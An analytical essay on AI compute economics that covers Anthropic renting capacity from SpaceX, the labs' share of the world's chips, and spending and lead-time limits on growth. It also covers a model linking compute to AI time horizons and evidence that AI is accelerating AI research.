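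Anthropic used the capacity from its SpaceX deal to relax its rationing. It said the chips would serve Claude Pro and Max subscribers, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the company would raise its usage limits. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the limits it planned to lift included those on Claude Code.

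SpaceX had chips to spare because xAI had built more capacity than its own products needed. xAI's chip utilization was only 11%, according to an internal memo reported by the Miami Herald. That figure may exaggerate how many chips were idle, because companies sometimes measure utilization as the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves, and even well-run data centers fall far short of 100% on that measure. SpaceX may also have had spare chips because slow connections and differences in hardware kept it from combining Colossus 1 with two sites more than 10 miles away, as Leodex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* reported, but this is unconfirmed.

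xAI moved its own training to Colossus 2, and Anthropic later rented part of that site as well. Over the full term, the rent of $1.25 billion a month would come to more than $40 billion, according to BASENOR's *Anthropic Will Pay SpaceX $1.25B/Month for AI Compute* (2026), but SpaceX can't count on that because either company can leave early.

Anthropic probably paid a large premium to get compute quickly. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and had the equivalent of roughly a million H100s on average that year, which works out to about $16,000 each. The true gap is smaller because Anthropic's rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI, too, suspects a large premium.

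The deal could still make financial sense, because Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and customers were waiting for capacity. At the full rate, the rent would be $3.75 billion a quarter. That is more than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, so the rent may account for much of the $5 billion of short-notice capacity that contributed to that quarter's loss.

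SpaceX and Anthropic chose to cooperate even though their models compete. SpaceX earned money from chips it wasn't using well, and Anthropic could serve customers who might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google too. In this way, a shortage can increase the world's useful compute without new construction, by leading a company with too few users to rent its chips to one that has more users than it can serve.

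### How a shortage slows and speeds up AI

A shortage slows AI development when a lab moves chips from research to customers. Suppose a lab plans to end a quarter with a million chips, 600,000 for research and 400,000 for serving customers. Demand then turns out to be 68% higher than planned, as it did at Anthropic, and the lab decides to meet all of it.

| What happens | Chips serving customers | Chips left for research |
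|---|---|---|
| Demand matches the plan | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Demand is 68% higher | 672,000 | 328,000 |
| Demand is 68% higher, and each chip serves 15% more | 584,000 | 416,000 |
| Demand is 68% higher, and each chip serves 77% more | 380,000 | 620,000 |

Without any gain in efficiency, the lab loses 45% of its research compute. If each chip can serve 77% more, the lab has slightly more research compute than it planned. It has a strong reason to have its engineers work on efficiency, because each chip they free can be used for experiments or to bring in revenue.

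The 77% comes from dividing Epoch AI's figure for a year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents by its figure for growth in compute:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.77

Spread evenly over the year, that is an improvement of about 15% a quarter. Efficiency gains can offset an unexpected surge in demand, but usually not within the same quarter. This helps explain why Anthropic limited its users and rented computing capacity from a competitor.

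Some of the gain comes from software. In a method called speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model fetches its data from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this lets the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as much text. In another method, the chips start on the next requests while they wait for the data they need from memory to finish the current ones.

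The shortage can't explain the whole 77%. Part of it probably comes from newer chips, because the memory speed that agents depend on has been growing faster than computing power. A lab that can't get new chips won't benefit from that part. Labs also want to cut costs even when chips are plentiful, and AI prices were already falling quickly before the 2026 shortage. Scarcity probably made efficiency more urgent, but nobody has measured how much extra improvement it caused.

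The 2026 shortage probably slowed research at the leading labs more than it sped it up in the short run. But labs can keep using efficient methods, and can run them on many more chips when new data centers open. These methods can also save computation in training, because labs often have a model write large numbers of practice answers and learn from the best ones.

### Who uses the world's compute

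Labs could rent compute from others in 2026 because labs didn't yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. The table compares Epoch AI's later median estimates for each lab with its higher and lower estimates of the compute running worldwide.

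| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

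The total is slightly more than half if only 12 million were running, so Epoch AI's conclusion depends on how quickly companies install new chips. Meta's figure is about as uncertain as Google DeepMind's, for the same reason. The estimates also leave out some of the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them could add as much as 5 percentage points.

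The rest of the world's compute has many uses. Smaller developers train their own models, and other companies run open-weight ones. Meta and Google use large numbers of chips to choose posts, videos and advertisements. Researchers also use chips for biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic can get some of this compute by outbidding its current users, but not all of it is easy to get. Meta is unlikely to give up chips that increase its advertising revenue, while a small developer that rents by the hour may have to give up capacity when prices rise. By the same estimates, the two labs together used about 18% to 24% of working compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can keep growing faster than the world's supply for a few more years.

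## How long compute can keep growing at this rate

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's supply, and a share can't grow beyond 100%. To show how soon this could matter, Epoch AI imagines two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the labs' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year:

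share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. At the same growth rates, if the world starts with 100 units and the labs with 20, the world adds 200 units in the first year and the labs need 60 of them, or 30%.

| Years from the start | Labs' share of all compute | Labs' share of the compute added that year |
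|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, the two labs would need more new compute than the whole world added. Their growth would probably slow well before that, because Google and Meta also want new chips.

Labs could reach this limit sooner. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the trend in chip sales, the two labs would reach 100% in less than three and a half years. The five largest labs together had roughly 38% to 51% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would reach 100% between early 2028 and the spring of 2029.

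OpenAI already expects its data center capacity to grow somewhat more slowly. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. Computing power would grow faster than capacity, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

Labs have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, but this has a limit too. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a lab could start later with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. If runs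 then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless labs made up the difference by using more chips at once.

### What continued growth would cost

Once the leading labs can't gain share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the world's compute to quadruple each year, spending would have to grow by:

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year

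The 1.49 is the yearly improvement in price-performance. Epoch AI suggested $1 trillion of AI spending in 2027 as a possible starting point. More recently, TrendForce forecast that the nine cloud companies it tracks will spend more than $1.5 trillion on capital projects in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to EconoTimes.

The table projects both figures into future years and compares them with world output. It assumes that world output is $110 trillion in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the total. It also assumes that output grows 3.1% a year, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

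| Year | Spending, from $1 trillion | Share of world output | Spending, from $1.5 trillion | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2.3% | $4.0 trillion | 3.4% |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | 6.0% | $10.8 trillion | 9.0% |

The higher figure for 2029 is about a third of current US output. By around 2032, either path would require more than the world produces.

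The leading labs could still gain share after 2027, so the whole industry wouldn't need to grow this fast right away. The higher path may also overstate the cost, because TrendForce's figure includes non-AI spending and some of the money covers higher component prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 41%. Better hardware explains part of that increase, but if component prices fell back, the same compute would cost less.

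Slower improvement in chips would raise the cost. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses an improvement rate of 1.36 times a year, based on the best data center chips. At that rate, spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year and would reach $8.7 trillion or $13.0 trillion in 2029.

Even tripling the world's compute each year would require spending to double each year. The nine cloud companies are on course to double their spending in 2026, but TrendForce forecasts growth of only 60% in 2027. With the usual improvement in chips, 60% more spending would buy about 2.4 times as much new compute as the year before. The world's compute may therefore grow more slowly than in Epoch AI's example, which would leave the labs less room to grow.

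There are weak signs that growth in chip sales has already slowed further. Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

### How large the investment already is

American businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, according to Klein. These figures include ordinary office computers and phone networks, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the AI boom than the total. If AI spending grew 2.7-fold in a year, it would take up about another 2% of GDP.

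Combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX has tripled since the start of 2025, but business spending on software has kept growing at the same pace as before ChatGPT's release.

### Whether larger projects take longer

Labs may also find it harder to spend money quickly. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model.

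Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. A larger expansion also depends on things that take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer for the results.

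| Lab's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

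Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds four to five years, hence the estimate of about one year per step. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. It acknowledged that the delay could be much shorter, because each tenfold increase might add only four months.

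The slowdown had not appeared a year later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Labs and cloud companies have also been placing new orders before they know how much they will earn from the previous ones, as Anthropic did with its commitments that run to 2045.

Construction has sped up too. The 2025 article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

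Even on the faster schedule, growth at the largest sites may be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Hyperion holds the record in January 2028, it will have about two and a half times the computing power that Colossus 2 had 14 months earlier, which implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Another site could set a higher record by then, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

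Lead times will probably matter more when labs need new chip factories. A company that decides in late 2026 to build one from scratch can't expect large numbers of chips until about 2031. It can order now rather than wait to see how investors judge earlier projects, but it will lose more money if demand falls short of expectations. In the meantime, labs could keep training runs growing quickly for a year or two by using a larger share of their compute for training.

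### Electricity, chips and data

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that shortages of electricity, chips and data were unlikely to stop the growth in training compute before about 2030, if investment continued. They expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. The United States is building power plants and linking data centers in different regions, and they think this will probably provide enough power for runs of around 10 gigawatts. Runs near 16 gigawatts could therefore lack enough electricity.

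They estimate that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, close to Epoch AI's figure. Until new factories open, the largest AI companies can keep growing by buying a greater share of the chips that existing ones produce. As in Epoch AI's example, this source of growth is temporary, so it can only postpone a shortage.

Memory is a more immediate problem. Bengio and colleagues published their report well before the memory shortage of late 2026, and new factories will relieve that shortage only slowly.

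Data could also become scarce. The public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and some models already train on nearly that much. Labs can add images and video, or have models generate training material. Generated material works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is riskier in areas such as strategic planning, where mistakes are harder to detect and can build up from one generation of models to the next.

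Bengio and colleagues are least certain about investment. They estimate that compute costs about $500 million for current frontier training runs and will cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Each further improvement may cost more than the last. Companies could also cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints, especially now that the large cloud companies depend more on outside money.

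The report forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply it by about 3,000. If both figures start from 2025, the forecast amounts to 2.6-fold growth a year, a considerable slowdown.

### Forecasts that were too low

The poor record of forecasts about AI is a reason for caution about predicting a slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little.

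The table shows several of these forecasts, along with an expert forecast for mathematics that Bengio and colleagues cite. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table's time horizon comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

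| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: around 2054 | September 2026 |

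Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic: developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%; the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were also close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI by the end of 2026 may be too high.

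Most of these forecasts were about what AI could do or earn, but TrendForce's and Wall Street's forecasts of spending have also been too low. These errors are a good reason to doubt any precise date for a slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect fourfold growth to continue for long, because a lab's share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%.

### Whether AI could pay for its own expansion

AI might make the world economy grow fast enough to support much more investment. GATE, an economic model of AI automation, implies that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be worthwhile. Epoch AI doubts this result because real investors would risk enormous sums on very uncertain returns.

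Faster economic growth alone would help little by 2029. If AI doubled the world's growth rate to 6.2% from 2027 onward, $7.2 trillion would still be about 5.5% of world output, compared with 6.0% in the table. Even if the world economy grew 20% a year, far faster than it ever has, the share would be nearly 4%. Companies would have to spend a much larger share of the world's income on AI, and they would do so only if AI earned enough to justify it.

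AI revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep up with spending. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue almost never double it in a year, according to You and Bye, but OpenAI has tripled its revenue and Anthropic has grown even faster. If their combined revenue of about $105 billion kept tripling each year, it would grow slightly faster than spending, which is increasing 2.7-fold a year, and would reach roughly $2.8 trillion by August 2029.

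That would still be well below $7.2 trillion, but the two labs' revenue would not have to cover the whole amount at once, because data centers last for years and other companies also earn money from AI. But customers would have to spend more than 2% of world output on two companies' products. They could afford this if AI replaced other costs, such as wages, or helped them produce much more. Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

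### Why slower growth would not be a halt

The world's compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Chips bought in earlier years would still work, and each year's spending would add better ones. In a year when the world's compute triples, two thirds of the compute at the end of the year is new. If spending then stayed flat, price-performance kept improving at the usual rate and no chips wore out, the total would grow as follows.

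| Years after spending stops rising | Total compute, if it was 1 at the start | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 74% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 63% |

If annual spending on chips stopped growing, the world would have almost six times as much compute after three years, compared with 27 times if compute had kept tripling every year. Growth would gradually slow toward 49% a year, the rate at which chips improve. Retiring old chips would lower these figures somewhat.

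Growth in the computing power of the largest training systems would slow more abruptly, because labs build them mostly from new chips. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that this computing power has been growing 3.55-fold a year and would grow only 1.4-fold a year once budgets stopped rising. A leading system in 2028 might cost $140 billion and have 2,000 times the computing power of one in 2022. With a fixed budget, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

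Better methods would also continue to improve models. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer with one whose budget never grows. They assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 each year. Combined with better chips, this multiplies the fixed-budget developer's effective compute by 3.8 each year. The frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 11.4-fold.

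Many measures of AI ability rise by a similar amount each time compute doubles, so the paper compares the two developers by how often their compute doubles:

log 3.8 ÷ log 11.4 ≈ 0.55

The developer with the fixed budget therefore advances at about 55% of the frontier developer's pace. If the frontier developer's time horizon doubles every seven months, the other developer's would double about every 13 months.

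The comparison assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate for everyone. If all labs' budgets stopped growing, the labs would have less new compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, so progress would probably slow to less than 55% of its earlier pace.

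## How much faster AI improves because of the added compute

Labs use added compute to train larger models and to run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Slower compute growth would weaken both sources of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines the two effects in one model. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The main result is that if compute takes twice as long to double, time horizon also takes twice as long to double.

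### How time horizon follows compute

The model starts from two equations, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

- Y is time horizon.
- C is the compute that goes into training a model.
- E is the compute that goes into experiments.
- A is the efficiency of the lab's methods. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute.
- λ, lambda, measures how much extra experiments help.
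- β, beta, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

In the first equation, time horizon is a function F of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. F can be almost any smooth function. In the second equation, running more experiments improves methods faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

The main result takes four steps. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one means that the quantity takes twice as long to double.

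1. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of C.
2. Time horizon grows at γ (gamma) times that rate. Gamma is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that gamma stayed constant.
3. Methods can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A must therefore settle at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. With compute growing as fast as it has, this takes a matter of months.
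4. If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total, R.

Putting these together gives:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

Gamma, lambda and beta are constants, so the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If the growth rate of research compute halves, a time horizon that used to double every 7 months doubles every 14 months.

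Whitfill and colleagues estimate gamma at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, research compute has to grow about 3.8-fold a year for time horizon to double every seven months. The table applies the formula to slower compute growth.

| Yearly growth in research compute | What it corresponds to | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | the 2019–2025 trend | 7 months |
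| 2.5-fold | the trend in world chip sales | 10 months |
| 1.96-fold | half the earlier growth rate | 14 months |
| 1.49-fold | fixed budgets and steadily better chips | 24 months |

With fixed budgets, progress would continue at about 30% of its earlier pace. This is lower than the 55% Fogelson and colleagues calculated because it includes the effect of labs finding better methods more slowly. If research compute stopped growing, progress would gradually fade.

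Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the main version of their model because they assume that compute is what limits experiments. In an appendix, they add researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts the growth rate of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, so time horizon doubles in just under 13 months.

### A test on two model families

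If gamma is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same methods, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the several model sizes differ greatly in training compute but very little in method.

The paper fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each model family and benchmark a different starting level. The slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left its largest model with too little data for its size. When the paper replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training result,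 R² rose to 0.949.

The fit is good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it is based on only two model families. Many of the 30 data points come from the same model scored on different benchmarks, so they are not independent. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

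The test also covers only the first equation. A straight line shows that larger training runs lengthen time horizon, but not whether better methods depend on experimental compute, which is the more disputed half of the model. The estimate of how fast methods improve is also imprecise. The paper's central estimate is that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

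A curve that flattens at higher compute (R² of 0.972) fits the points slightly better than a straight line. If that curve is right, each further increase in compute lengthens time horizon by less, and slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizon more than the main version suggests.

### The forecast for 2033 and what has changed since

The forecast uses OpenAI's plans as The Information reported them in September 2025. OpenAI expected its compute to grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at the slower rate after 2030. On that path, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the earlier trend continued. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than if the trend continued.

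Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. Suppose time horizon doubles every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away still arrives after 35 months, but one ten doublings away arrives after 104 months instead of 70. If returns to compute also diminish, as in the flattening curve, one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

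Time horizon has grown much faster than the model's starting rate of one doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its measurements with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A forum post from about the same time, *METR Time Horizons*, describes growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

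In the model, faster compute growth can't explain this. Research compute would have to grow about 25-fold a year for time horizon to double every 89 days, but OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Either gamma has risen, or methods have improved in a way that the second equation leaves out. Reasoning models could have caused both changes.

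AI reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take 5.8 more doublings. At 89 days per doubling, AI would get there around September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At seven months per doubling, it would take until 2029. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, so it is reasonable to use the 89-day doubling time for both.

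The measurements have become less certain. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute budget in 2026, so its spending has not slowed so far. But the forecast slowdown was not due until about 2028, so it is too early to judge that prediction. The main reason to expect a slowdown is still that the top labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute.

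### What labs spend on experiments and people

The model requires training and experiments to grow at similar rates. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for a minority at MiniMax and Z.ai. Whitfill and colleagues also use a one-tenth share in the version of the model with diminishing returns.

They argue that their result would hold even if labs shifted compute between final training runs and experiments, provided that labs already divided it according to what each use contributes. With their value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, labs that did this would divide their compute almost evenly. Labs instead use about nine times as much compute for everything else as for final runs. Either experiments contribute much more than the model implies, or a large part of the other nine tenths goes to work that the model doesn't include under experiments,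 such as generating training data. The result therefore depends on the proportions staying roughly constant.

A lab could use this imbalance to delay a slowdown. With the paper's value of gamma, doubling the final run's share of compute from 10% to 20% would make the next model's time horizon about 37% longer, equal to about three months of progress at the old pace. The lab would have 11% less compute for experiments, so its methods would improve more slowly for a while. It could repeat this only two or three times before it had no more compute to shift.

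Labs also spend more on research compute than on the people who use it. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff in the first nine months of 2025. For Z.ai, the ratio was about two and a half to one in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff, a figure that also includes all its remaining costs. If companies spend on each according to its usefulness, compute is at least as important to research as people are. But high chip prices or a shortage of researchers worth hiring could produce the same pattern.

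### Whether AI can speed up research without more chips

The most serious objection to the model is that AI now does some of the research. If AI systems found better methods much faster than people could, progress might accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software-only singularity, better AI finds still better methods, faster and faster, with no new hardware. Whitfill and colleagues' main equation rules this out because it treats compute as the only limit on research. In a July 2026 note listed by METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a newer paper that models this feedback.

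The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

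METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that a single jump at the release of Mythos fits the public models about as well as a faster trend does, but that including the unreleased models makes the faster trend much clearer.

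Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold for this kind of acceleration if it observes or expects AI to make progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

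OpenAI's figures show that AI agents are still much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

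Success at 46% of tasks implies a fairly modest speed-up if people still do the rest. If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, and the ones agents completed took none of the researcher's time, the researcher would finish about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real speed-up could be larger, because an agent that fails may still do much of the task, and researchers can try ideas they would once have skipped. It could also be smaller, because people have to check what agents produce.

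These agents use a lot of compute themselves. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI pays less than the list price for its own models, but a lab that replaces human effort with agents still needs chips to run them.

### Why experiments still need compute

Cotra explains why AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, those have to improve by much more than twice as fast to make up for the part that stays the same:

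required speed-up in methods = (1 + s) ÷ s

Here s is the share of progress that comes from methods. A forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, puts it at perhaps 60% to 80%, which means methods would have to improve about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. If the share is only half, as the numbers in Whitfill and colleagues' paper imply, methods would have to improve three times as fast.

Better methods depend on both researchers and experiments. In Cotra's simplest version, the two matter equally, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling that pace with the same compute would therefore take nine times as much research labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

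Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from its internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such reports are weak evidence because people can easily notice how quickly an agent writes code and overlook the time they spend waiting for experiments. The forum essay uses a lower engineering speed-up of 1.6 times and concludes that overall progress would be only 15% to 20% faster.

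In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli questions the assumption that experimental compute stays the same. A lab whose researchers become more productive has more ideas worth testing, so it has good reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

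For example, suppose AI makes a lab's researchers four times as productive. With the same compute, methods improve about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the lab also quadruples its research compute, methods improve four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of that increase and compute the other 45%.

By this reasoning, part of the 80% of the acceleration that METR guessed was due to AI is due to chips. Splitting that 80% in a ratio of 55 to 45 attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, so rules limiting research compute would be more effective than METR's estimate suggests.

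Anthropic's published spending gives this argument only limited support. If all the compute spending in the first half of 2026 that didn't go to serving customers went to research, the company spent on research compute at a rate of at least $11.9 billion a year, about 2.9 times the 2025 rate. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so the rate grew roughly fourfold a year.

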